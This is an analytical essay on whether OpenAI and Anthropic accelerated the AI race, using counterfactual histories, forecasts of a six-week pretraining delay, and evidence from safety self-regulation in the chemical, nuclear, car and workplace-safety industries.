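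The emails are good evidence of the founders' motives, although the two sides in a lawsuit publish what helps them. They are much weaker evidence of what Google would have done without a rival. Altman's premise that AI was going to happen anyway is a counterfactual claim, and a convenient one for someone who wanted to build AI.

They also suggest a counterfactual that needs only a small change to history. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had joined. Suppose that Ilya Sutskever, whom OpenAI had recruited from Google, and a few others had accepted, and the project had collapsed.

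Without OpenAI, much of the science behind chatbots would probably have arrived anyway, but the public might have waited much longer to use one. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models, in 2017. By 2021 Google had also built LaMDA, a fluent chatbot, but it let very few people outside the company use it. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the *New York Times* reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red" and reassigned teams to work on AI products, which suggests that the release pushed Google to move faster.

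OpenAI's founders wanted to stop Google from being the only company to build AI as capable as humans (AGI), and they probably sped up everyone's progress toward it. It is less clear whether they failed by their own standards. In 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote that part of OpenAI's purpose was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", in which one person controls AGI. A race makes that outcome less likely, at least while the race lasts.

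This history is hard to take much further. Without OpenAI there would have been no Anthropic and no Safe Superintelligence, since their founders met or made their names there. xAI might not have existed either, because Musk started it in 2023 after falling out with OpenAI. Removing OpenAI in 2015 therefore removes up to four labs by 2026, and we would have to guess what everyone at them would have done instead.

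### Where would Anthropic's people, money and chips have gone?

Less would have changed if Anthropic had never been founded in 2021, because OpenAI, Google and GPT-3 would still have existed. We still have to decide what would have happened to everything the company used.

Even without the lab, its founders would more plausibly have left OpenAI than stayed. They left largely because they distrusted OpenAI's leaders, so a history in which they stayed must also change either what they believed or how OpenAI behaved. After leaving, they could have set up a small research non-profit, joined DeepMind, or gone their separate ways.

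Refusals from its investors probably wouldn't have stopped the company from forming either. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who worries about AI risk, led its first funding round, which raised $124 million. If he had declined, venture capitalists would probably have stepped in, because well-known AI researchers had little trouble raising money. The smallest change to history that removes the company is therefore one in which the founders don't want to start a company.

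If Anthropic had not existed, much of the money later invested in it would probably have gone into AI anyway. Google and Amazon both invested billions in Anthropic. Google was already building its own models, and Amazon had no leading model, so it would have had good reason to back another developer. Some of the people who bought Anthropic's shares in 2026 would have bought shares in other AI companies instead, but others might have invested in something unrelated.

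Advanced chips were scarce in 2023, so any that Anthropic didn't use would have gone to a different customer, quite possibly another AI developer. This argument weakens over several years, because Anthropic's large orders also give chipmakers and data-centre builders a reason to expand.

Other start-ups offer partial evidence about whether another company would have taken Anthropic's place. Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in June 2023, but by the following March Microsoft had hired most of its staff. xAI, which started two years after Anthropic, did produce competitive models. Investors were willing to fund another competitor, but funding didn't guarantee that it would build frontier models.

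### The case that Anthropic sped AI up

Critics often begin with what the founders did before Anthropic existed. Dario Amodei and several colleagues led the work on GPT-2, GPT-3 and the scaling laws, which persuaded much of the industry that larger models were worth the money. All of this had happened by 2020, so it would have happened even if Anthropic had not been founded in 2021 and isn't an effect of the company. It is still a fair objection to the idea that people who fear AI should work on building it.

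A stronger argument concerns what the company did later. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, explains why a former employee who joined in October 2024 and rose to lead a research infrastructure team no longer feels sure that the world is better off with Anthropic in it. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic significantly accelerated the race in three ways:

- It advanced the frontier itself.
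- It helped Chinese developers, who trained their models on the outputs of Anthropic's, a technique called distillation.
- It put pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

A little algebra helps to see which of these could matter most. Suppose Anthropic reaches some milestone first, and the runner-up reaches it *d* months later. Suppose also that competition from Anthropic has made the runner-up *r* months faster than it would otherwise have been. Without Anthropic, the milestone would then have arrived later by

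*d* + *r* months.

The first term is probably small, since the leading US companies are, by Amodei's estimate, rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic sped AI up by years, nearly all of that speedup must have come from *r*, its effect on its rivals. But *r* could be negative if Anthropic slowed OpenAI down by taking some of its best researchers.

The letter provides little direct evidence about *r*. Since leaving, Zarkesh has had hundreds of conversations with people at other labs, in AI safety and in the media, but doesn't name any project that OpenAI or Google sped up because of Anthropic. OpenAI and Google also compete with each other. Altman reportedly declared his own "code red" in December 2025 because of Google's progress.

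Without Claude, Chinese developers could still have used distillation, by training on the outputs of OpenAI's or Google's models. Anthropic therefore sped them up only to the extent that Claude was better or easier to copy than those models.

Zarkesh is more convincing about how Anthropic reasons, having watched it from inside. If you believe that Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, you have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and you can more easily justify compromises that prevent it from falling behind. Zarkesh found the bar disturbingly high for decisions that might make Anthropic lose its position. By this account, the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable.

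Amodei accepts part of this. He denies that a race to the top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but he also writes that being ahead gives a company more power to raise others' standards and "also accelerates the field". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic's strategy therefore makes its rivals run two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards better safety practices. He thinks this is a bad trade-off if even the best practices are far from adequate.

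Both sides agree that a lab can influence others without being in front, though Amodei says in a footnote that this doesn't work "quite as powerfully". They disagree about how much more influence Anthropic gets from being in first place and how much that speeds up AI development worldwide, but neither side estimates either amount.

### What defenders reply

Defenders argue that the public race began without Anthropic, since OpenAI started it by releasing ChatGPT while Anthropic was still holding back the first Claude. Anthropic's first product followed months later.

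But Anthropic may have influenced the release of ChatGPT. In *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (2023), the journalists Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported that OpenAI's leaders decided to launch a chatbot quickly after rumours spread internally that Anthropic was developing one. If so, Anthropic sped up the race with a product it was holding back, though probably not by much, because OpenAI was already planning to release GPT-4 early in 2023. Emails among OpenAI's managers from the autumn of 2022 could show how much the rumours mattered.

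Defenders also make a broader reply, that critics compare Anthropic with a world without an AI race, which was never a real option. They argue that OpenAI and Google would have led a race anyway, and that fewer of the people running it would have worried about catastrophe. Someone else might have published the first scaling policy, or held back a model like Mythos while partners repaired security flaws, but defenders think it would have taken longer.

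Amodei sometimes argues, as he did in September, that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or put it in the hands of authoritarian powers. That is a reason for some company in a democracy to build AI, but not for Anthropic in particular, because OpenAI and Google would still have been building it without Anthropic.

Defenders of Anthropic also need consistent assumptions about how rivals respond to it. Many say that rivals would have moved just as fast without Anthropic, but that they adopted its safety practices because they compete with it for staff and customers. If competition is strong enough to spread safety practices, it should also push rivals to match Anthropic's speed. Critics can make the opposite mistake if they blame Anthropic for its rivals' haste but say those rivals would have adopted the same safety practices anyway. Either side might be right, but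 each needs to explain why Anthropic would affect its rivals' speed but not their safety practices, or the reverse.

Labs were already racing to build more capable models, so one more competitor may have added little to their speed. Few of them were competing on safety, so a safety-focused lab may have made more difference there. But a critic could answer that safety practices are easier to copy on paper than in practice, while no lab can fake a faster model for long.

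Zarkesh points out that Anthropic's defenders have a motive to think badly of its competitors, because the more they trust OpenAI, the harder it is for them to justify racing against it. Zarkesh became more doubtful about Anthropic as other labs came to share many of its concerns. But the relevant comparison is with the OpenAI that would have existed without Anthropic. If OpenAI's leaders now take the risks more seriously partly because of Anthropic's example, their present attitude counts in Anthropic's favour, and we can't assume they would have had it otherwise.

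### Three histories without Anthropic

The verdict on Anthropic depends mostly on what would have taken its place. The table below compares the real world with three alternative histories that differ only in what replaces Anthropic. The entries are informed guesses about Anthropic's effect.

| Outcome | Founders stay at OpenAI | Founders run a small safety non-profit | An ordinary start-up takes Anthropic's place |
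|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own conduct | Slightly more careful than OpenAI would have been | No comparable products | Much more careful |
| Rivals' conduct | Mixed, as OpenAI lost careful staff | Somewhat better | Better |
| Law | Unclear | Slightly stronger | Stronger |
| Pace of AI | A little faster | Faster | About the same |
| Chance of catastrophe | Unclear | Higher if speed matters most | Lower |

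Someone who imagines an ordinary start-up in Anthropic's place will almost automatically conclude that Anthropic did good, because the start-up would have competed just as much without doing the safety work. If they imagine a small non-profit instead, Anthropic is an extra competitor, and they have to weigh how much it sped up AI development against its better safeguards.

The non-profit scenario changes history the least, since the founders could easily have chosen it and Anthropic began by doing research without a product. But that column also has to include what the investors would have done with their money. If they had put it into another start-up, the world would have had the extra competitor and, from the non-profit, some of the safety research, though probably not a frontier lab that took the research seriously. Compared with that outcome, Anthropic's effect on the pace of AI would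 shrink towards zero, and its effect on safety would be smaller than in the last column.

### Why the real history looks inevitable

Knowing what happened makes it harder to judge what would have happened otherwise. In *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked them how likely each possible ending had been. He first told some of them how the war had ended, but he gave different groups different endings, so some of these endings were false. People who had been told an ending rated it as more likely than people who had not.

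OpenAI's staff didn't foresee how popular ChatGPT would be, though it now looks like something that was bound to happen around then. Hao and Warzel report that before the launch, staff bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. It reached a million users in five days. We therefore shouldn't be confident that, without ChatGPT, another company's chatbot would have set off the same race a few months later.

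Imagining an alternative in detail can lead people to overestimate how likely it was. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Philip Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow found that experts on the Cuban missile crisis thought other endings more likely after working through specific ways they could have happened. A detailed story about Anthropic's founders making OpenAI safe from the inside may likewise seem more probable than it was.

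Long causal chains lose certainty here too. Suppose a critic argues that without Anthropic:

1. Less money would have gone into AI.
2. OpenAI and Google would then have felt less pressure.
3. They would therefore have trained new models more slowly.
4. Researchers would have used the extra time to make AI safer.
5. That work would have lowered the chance of catastrophe.

If each of the five steps is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole chain is 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% likely. The remaining 67% is not the probability that Anthropic reduced the risk, because the chance of catastrophe without Anthropic might have been the same, or lower for some other reason. The defenders' story, in which Anthropic's example spreads to rivals, then into law, and then prevents a disaster, also becomes less likely with each uncertain step.

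### Modelling a six-week delay

Forecasters can quantify a counterfactual when fewer steps link an action to its effect. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a mathematical model of how AI progress speeds up further AI progress. When Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next pretraining run by six weeks, the group compared modelled histories with and without the delay. Based on this comparison, Lifland's median estimate was that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days.

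Two and a half days is 6% of six weeks, so the effect is about the same as if Anthropic had done all its research at 94% of its usual speed for those six weeks. The effect is this small because the forecasters assumed that the company would delay one pretraining run and continue the rest of its research and development.

The group's other work helps explain why one run matters so little to them. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) discuss an OpenAI proposal to cap how well pretrained models can predict text. They think it plausible that developers could already turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher through later stages of training alone. They also warn that developers who keep finding better algorithms while holding off on using them can catch up very quickly afterwards. Similarly, a model that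 Anthropic starts training in January can include whatever the company learned in November and December.

The effect of a six-week delay to Anthropic's next pretrained model also depends on how close existing models are to dangerous capabilities. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down much. They roughly mean AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. Lifland thinks the forecasting model's figure is slightly too low. If such AI is that close and existing pretrained models are nearly sufficient for it, delaying the next one can't make much difference. If dangerous capabilities could come only from Anthropic's next pretrained model, the delay would postpone them by the full six weeks.

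The group's estimates for other measures are much larger. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's computing power used to make AI more capable.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run (Lifland) | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research (Lifland) | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
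| 60–90 day wait of the same kind (Lifland) | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities, from January 2027 (Larsen and Dean) | Rapid, AI-driven progress | About a year |

A two-week wait slows progress more than a single six-week delay because it applies to every new model. The lost time can also build up, because slower research delays the next model. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days, which they considered a small effect because researchers would keep working with the previous, only slightly worse model. Their agreement with Lifland isn't independent confirmation, since any error in the forecasting model would affect both results.

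Amodei's description of six weeks as "very substantial" is consistent with Lifland's estimate of two to three days. Amodei was comparing the delay with Anthropic's lead over its rivals, which may be only a few months, while Lifland was estimating when the world will face dangerous AI. A lab can therefore lose much of its lead through a delay that gives everyone else very little extra time, especially when its competitors are close behind.

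The estimate covers only Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company was also moving technical staff to safety work from the teams responsible for pushing the frontier. Larsen and Dean note that slowing AI down means either reducing an input, such as computing power or labour, or using the inputs less efficiently. Moving these staff reduces the labour for capabilities work, so Anthropic's measures together should cause a longer delay than the pretraining decision alone. A delay measured in days also leaves out any improvement the staff make to the model's alignment or the security of its weights.

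The estimate also leaves out how rivals might respond. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends pauses in which one lab stops training, moves its staff to alignment and products, and resumes if the others don't follow. Most of the benefit of such a pause would come from the chance that other labs follow. If Anthropic's delay raised the chance of an industry-wide agreement by 5 percentage points, and the agreement would delay dangerous capabilities by a year, the expected gain would be 0.05 × 365, or about 18 days, seven times the direct effect.

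The same applies to legislation. Amodei announced the delay in an essay that proposed federal legislation, and he said Anthropic's voluntary measures demonstrated its belief in the principles behind the proposal. He proposed, among other things, a compulsory waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. If Anthropic's example made that law 10 percentage points more likely to pass, it would add about six days to the expected delay.

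These indirect effects could also be harmful. A less careful rival might use the six weeks to overtake Anthropic, and dangerous capabilities would then arrive on almost the same date but at a worse company.

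## What have studies of safety leadership in other industries been able to show?

Nobody can yet check the forecasters' estimates of Anthropic's delay against what happened. Researchers who study older industries have decades of data on pollution, breakdowns, crashes and injuries, but they have still often struggled to tell whether safety leadership made a difference. In chemicals, nuclear power, cars and ordinary workplaces, their ability to tell has depended heavily on the number of companies and the quality of the records.

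### Chemical companies that made a promise

A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. It hurt the reputation of the whole chemical industry, because most of the public didn't distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. The programme didn't require outside checks of the results, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled no members for falling short.

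King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, became cleaner. They used the reports of toxic emissions that US factories have had to file since 1987. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies up to 1996, and 130 of the companies were members in 1990. King and Lenox gave more weight to emissions of more dangerous chemicals, then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below the level predicted from its size and line of business.

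The companies that joined tended to be large and well known, and they were dirtier than others in the same business. They then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, as in the airline study, the gap was no longer statistically significant. But that test can measure the effect of membership only in companies that joined or left during the study, and few did. The test may have found no significant gap because the programme did no harm, or because there was too little data.

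Responsible Care may have helped reduce emissions even though its members improved more slowly than non-members. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, and improvement sped up after 1990, but only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned the attention of campaigners and officials towards companies that hadn't joined. If so, comparing the two groups would make the programme look useless even though it had helped. However, Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, which could have sped up the improvement without the programme.

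### Why might members do worse?

A company with a bad record has the most to gain from joining a respected industry association, and once it has joined, it may feel less pressure to improve. King and Lenox compare membership to insurance, since a company that had an accident could point to the association's programme as proof that it had followed accepted practice. Membership protects a careless company in this way only as long as outsiders can't easily tell which members are careful.

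But members could also do worse even if the programme had no effect on them. Companies with plants that were hard to clean up may have been more likely to join, or members may have reported their emissions more honestly and so looked dirtier.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove the effect of which companies chose to join the programme. They used instrumental variables, which are factors that make a company more likely to join but have no other effect on the plant being studied. Their earlier working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, following the programme's codes will cost the company less, so it is more likely to join. If Dow joins, its Louisiana plant also belongs to a member, for reasons unrelated to that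 plant or its surroundings.

Some invented numbers show how this gives an estimate. Suppose 60% of plants whose sister plants are under pressure belong to members, compared with 40% of other plants, and that the first group pollutes 2% more on average. If the pressure affects these plants only through membership, a 20-point rise in membership has raised pollution by 2%, so joining raises it by

2% / 0.20 = 10%.

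Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution in their sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the estimated increase equaled roughly four years of reductions.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this estimate. First, the working paper, which used a smaller sample of 2,735 plants, found no statistically significant effect on pollution intensity, with a plausible range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. The published estimate for intensity, a 15.1% increase, is outside that range. Second, the method assumes that companies don't transfer what they learn from one plant to another. If Dow used its New Jersey improvements in Louisiana, the estimate would be wrong. Still, both versions make a large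 reduction in pollution unlikely. The working paper also shows that simple comparisons can mislead. Members' plants appeared to be about 20% more polluting, but correcting for which companies joined reduced the difference to between 3% and 5%.

The same two researchers got the opposite result when they looked at accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69.3% reduction. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, they still found a benefit, but it was less than a quarter as large, at 0.66 accidents.

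Perhaps members worked harder to prevent accidents because an explosion makes the news and embarrasses the whole industry, while few people notice slightly higher emissions. Anyone who measured only accidents or only emissions would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

The research may itself have changed Responsible Care. From 2005 the programme required every member to get independent certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that a federal report credited his and Lenox's work with directly helping to improve the programme.

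### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Owners of US nuclear plants responded by setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, accredits their training and shares lessons among them. By the end of 1980, every US utility running or building a nuclear plant had joined.

The best-known account of what followed is Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, which draws on well over 100 interviews. Rees describes appalling safety practices before the accident and presents INPO as a powerful force for change, largely through pressure from other owners. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session every year where chief executives see the plants ranked from best to worst. No executive wants to be last in front of the rest of the industry.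 A plant's rating also affects what its owner pays for insurance, according to a presentation by Wallace (2011).

Plants certainly improved. Wallace's figures show that a typical plant in the 1980s produced 63% of the electricity it could have and had seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year. Thirty years after INPO's founding, the typical plant produced 91% and had none. Each emergency shutdown strains the equipment and relies on the safety systems to work, so fewer of them should mean a lower risk of a serious accident.

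Yearly counts of unplanned shutdowns can exaggerate progress, because a reactor closed for repairs can't have one. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, therefore measured the risk of an unplanned shutdown while a reactor was running. They studied 5,349 periods of operation at 47 reactors, allowing for how recently each reactor had refuelled and how long it had last been closed. The average risk was 20% lower in 1980–85 than in 1976–79, and 49% lower in 1986–91.

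Reactors usually improve as their operators gain experience, but the gains tend to slow after about ten years. The reactors that David and colleagues studied improved faster in their second decade, and those with the worst records before the Three Mile Island accident improved most. David and colleagues think this fits the reforms that followed the accident, many of which took years to complete, but they say they can't tell from their results how much of the improvement came from the reforms.

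Dividing the credit among the reformers is even harder. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, also demanded better training and control rooms, inspected plants more often, and kept several closed for years in the late 1980s. The owners had strong reasons of their own to improve. As Devanney points out in an opinion piece, they were in effect insuring one another, because the Price-Anderson Act makes them share the cost of a large accident at any US plant. Every owner joined INPO within two years, so there were no non-members to compare them with.

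The owners' fear of another accident is a confounder, because it could have led them both to set up INPO and to run their plants more carefully. But INPO may also have been how they acted on that fear. Without it, each owner might have worried about the others' plants and had no way to inspect them.

INPO's influence also depended on the regulator. King and Lenox report that INPO twice showed the NRC an assessment it had made of a plant, and that in one case the NRC then ordered a shutdown. Rees called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet", there to deal with owners who ignored their peers. At Peach Bottom, a troubled plant in Pennsylvania, INPO helped force out the managers, but only after the NRC had closed the plant in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty. An owner facing both organisations might not be able to say which had persuaded it to change.

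A result from David and colleagues is a reason to be wary of relying on safety scores. Before the Three Mile Island accident, the plant's undamaged reactor had the lowest measured risk of all 47 reactors, with a quarter of the average risk of an unplanned shutdown. Yet it had the same valve flaw that played a major role in the accident at the reactor next door.

### Who put seat belts in cars?

In 1959 Volvo began fitting a new seat belt designed by Nils Bohlin, an engineer from the aviation industry. It held both the chest and the hips, and a driver could fasten it with one hand. It was the first practical belt with three anchor points, though not the first of its kind, according to Hagerty's *Three-point seatbelts patent was granted on this day in 1962*. By 1963 all Volvos had it in the front seats, and the company let every other carmaker use the design for free, according to Lemelson-MIT's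 *Nils Bohlin*. This "open patent" gave Volvo credit for the invention.

Nearly every car now has the kind of seat belt Volvo gave away, but this isn't clear evidence of a successful race to the top, because giving away a design only makes it cheaper to copy. Rivals might have paid for a licence or found another design, and for years many of them did neither. SlashGear's *Why Volvo Gave Away The Use Of Their Most Valuable Invention* notes that belts became standard in all new American cars only in 1968. That was nine years after Volvo's example and the same year that federal law began to require them.

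At a conference in October 1967, Bohlin presented a study of 28,000 accidents, which reported that the belt cut the risk of injury or death by as much as 75%. Lemelson-MIT says this helped inspire the US rule, but the government had issued the rule that February. Officials may have seen Volvo's figures earlier, but Congress had passed the law behind the rule in 1966, after the campaigner Ralph Nader had attacked the industry in *Unsafe at Any Speed*. The study also had weaknesses, because Volvo was evaluating its own product and people who chose to wear belts may also have driven more carefully.

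Seat belts also protect only the people who wear them. About one in seven American drivers wore one in the early 1980s, and about four in ten did by 1987, after many states had made it compulsory. Because the states acted in different years, researchers can compare those with and without a law, as in the tobacco study. They can't make that comparison for Volvo's decision, because it applied to every carmaker at once. Most plausibly, Volvo made a good belt available, and laws put it in other companies' cars and led more people to wear it.

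Ford had tried to lead on safety three years before Volvo. Its 1956 cars had stronger door latches and a steering wheel designed to reduce chest injuries to the driver. Buyers could pay extra for seat belts and a padded dashboard, and Ford advertised these features heavily. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year. Ford went back to advertising style and power, and many people in the industry concluded that safety doesn't sell.

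But Chevrolet had also outsold Ford the year before. Between the 1955 and 1956 models, Ford's production fell by about 3% and Chevrolet's by about 8%, so Ford gained on its rival. These figures give little support to the lesson that Detroit drew, though they don't prove that safety sold cars, because 1955 had been an exceptional year for Chevrolet and its sales might have fallen more than Ford's anyway. A company that leads on safety can set safety back if its example seems to fail, even if that impression comes from misreading the sales figures.

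### What random assignment makes possible

California's safety agency chose some workplaces for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. Random choice mostly removes the usual reasons for doubting a comparison like this, such as inspectors picking the workplaces they think most dangerous or careful owners volunteering. The comparison also doesn't rely on the assumptions about sister plants that the pollution study needed.

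Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for compensating injured workers. Levine's team found no sign that inspections reduced sales, jobs, wages or a company's chances of survival. The Department of Labor's review of the study explains that the team compared changes over time at the inspected workplaces with changes at the comparison group, which also removes the effect of any lasting differences between the groups that arose by chance.

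Random assignment would have achieved little with far fewer workplaces and injuries. If injuries occur independently, a count of *N* typically varies by about √*N* by chance. To distinguish a 9% reduction from chance at the usual threshold for statistical significance, a study needs about 900 injuries in each group. With 409 workplaces in a group, that is an average of only two or three per workplace.

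If each frontier lab had a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe, it would take 90,000 years of one lab's work to observe 900 catastrophes. Even a strategy that halved the risk would be hard to detect, because we would still need about 25 catastrophes among the labs that didn't use it.

The uninspected workplaces in the California study knew they might be next, and some may have become safer for that reason. The 9% figure therefore compares being inspected with knowing that an inspection is possible. If the state had abolished its inspectors, injuries might have risen everywhere, and we couldn't estimate the increase from this comparison. The study also tests regulation rather than leadership. Randomly selecting companies for inspection works for studying regulation, but a government can't randomly choose which industries have a safety leader like Volvo.

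### How much carries over to AI labs?

Frontier AI is worse placed for research than any of these industries, though for different reasons in each case.

| | Chemicals | Nuclear power | Cars | Workplaces | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | About 1,500 companies | 47 reactors in the main study | Dozens of carmakers, millions of cars | 818 workplaces | About nine companies |
| Accidents | A few per 100 plants each year | One meltdown, many unplanned shutdowns | Thousands of deaths a year | Injuries common | Many small incidents, no catastrophe |
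| Agreed measures | Toxic emissions, accidents | Unplanned shutdowns | Deaths and injuries | Injuries and compensation costs | Disputed |
| Records | Public emissions reports | Public shutdown data, private INPO ratings | Accident reports | Injury and compensation records | Held mostly by the labs |
| Regulation | Pollution laws, but no outside check on the codes at first | Strong, with power to close plants | Weak until the late 1960s | Inspections and fines | New disclosure laws, no routine inspections |

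The lesson of Responsible Care about who joins applies well to AI labs. A lab with weak safeguards has a lot to gain from publishing a safety framework, especially if few outsiders can judge them. Google and xAI, for example, had frameworks but did badly in FAR.AI's tests. As with the chemical companies, we can't assume that adopting a framework made a lab safer, or conclude that frameworks did nothing just because the labs that have them are no safer than the rest.

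AI labs also share a reputation, as chemical companies did after Bhopal. One lab's disaster could bring public anger and strict laws on all of them, which gives each lab a reason to care about the others' safety. But King and Lenox warn that an industry can protect its reputation by changing what people think instead of fixing the problem.

INPO looks like a model for AI because it succeeded in an industry with few companies and without ranking them publicly. METR's staff inside Anthropic have some of the same access as INPO's inspectors, but they can't raise the company's insurance costs or call in a regulator with the power to shut it down. Nuclear plants also competed much less than AI labs do. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees, list this limited competition and the regulator behind INPO among the reasons it succeeded. An owner who closed a reactor for repairs lost money but didn't let a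 rival decide the industry's future. When a White House commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, its co-chairman said it would have to be in addition to strong federal regulation, Claims Journal (2010) reported.

Antitrust law may also make it hard for competing labs to copy the nuclear industry's discipline. King and Lenox note that it often limits how far companies can punish one another for breaking a joint agreement. A government can impose penalties beyond those limits.

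Volvo's example is most relevant to safety methods that others can easily copy. If a lab publishes a cheap way to block jailbreaks, its rivals can test and adopt it within months. But a seat belt protects the person who buys the car, while a filter that stops someone from getting help with a biological weapon protects strangers and sometimes annoys paying customers by refusing harmless questions. Rivals therefore have less to gain from copying the filter than carmakers had from copying the seat belt, which still needed a law to become standard.

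The two voluntary programmes also began after disasters, Responsible Care after Bhopal and INPO after Three Mile Island. Volvo was responding to deaths that occurred every day. Safety-focused labs hope to persuade their competitors before the first catastrophe, while people still disagree about the danger. These industries give us very little evidence about whether that can work.

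## What records and experiments would give a better answer?

Much of the missing evidence about AI labs is ordinary information that somebody once had. In 2023, managers at OpenAI knew why they wanted a safety framework, and in November 2026, Anthropic's engineers knew what they would have done with the six weeks. It may be too late to collect that evidence properly, but labs, their critics and outside evaluators could record future decisions.

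### Predictions fixed in advance

People can test a theory of change if its supporters make predictions with specific dates and state beforehand what would count as failure. Medical researchers register their trials in advance so that they can't choose the most flattering outcome afterwards. Registering predictions would help most with the race to the top, because both sides now pick their examples after seeing which practices spread.

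Labs seldom make claims that would suit such a test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify. Critics can be vague too. Mowshowitz, for example, never said how long a pause would have to be to prove him wrong about Anthropic.

Holden Karnofsky's hopes for the new RSP would have made a good registered prediction. In February 2026 he wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it would be great if other companies published Risk Reports and Roadmaps and sought external review. He conceded that the policy doesn't force anyone to make these documents good. But outsiders can compare them, so if other companies committed to producing them and Anthropic did its own well, its rivals would feel pressure to do theirs well too. The amount of pressure would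 depend on how worried people were about AI.

Whether any lab had done this by December 2026 depends on what counts as a comparable document. In an August update to its GPT-5.6 system card, for instance, OpenAI concluded that neither of the models it was releasing had reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. But a system card describes particular models, while Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all the company's models together, including those it uses only internally. OpenAI also writes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Karnofsky thinks these differ from a Risk Report, which is supposed to describe the level of risk whatever it turns out to be. Without a rule for which documents count, a supporter of Anthropic could treat OpenAI's as a success and a critic could dismiss them.

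A test registered in February could have prevented that argument:

| Part of the test | What to register |
|---|---|
| Claim | Anthropic's example leads other labs to publish company-wide risk reports and safety roadmaps |
| Labs | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI |
| Deadline | 31 December 2026, with a second count a year later |
| A risk report counts if | It assesses the overall danger from all the lab's models, including internal ones, and explains the decision to proceed |
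| A roadmap counts if | It sets specific safety goals with target dates, beyond what the law requires |
| Excluded | System cards, and safety cases for a single model or training run |
| Comparison | Similar disclosures that Anthropic has not promoted, counted over the same period |
| Judges | Three people with no ties to any lab, deciding by majority |

Each side should also register how likely it thinks each result is. Suppose they agree that at least one rival has a 50% chance of publishing a roadmap by the deadline if Anthropic's example matters, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. A roadmap would then multiply the odds that the example matters by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and the absence of one would multiply them by 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. For a risk report the chances might be 70% and 60%, because regulators already ask for much of the same information. A risk report would multiply the odds by only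 1.17, so they would learn little from it.

The starting date also needs care, because Anthropic had already tried out a risk report before February. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) came out in October. A rival that began drafting its own report before February might have been copying Anthropic, but it couldn't have been responding to the new RSP. At registration, the organisers should ask each lab whether it is already preparing something similar. Some will refuse to answer, and the organisers can record that.

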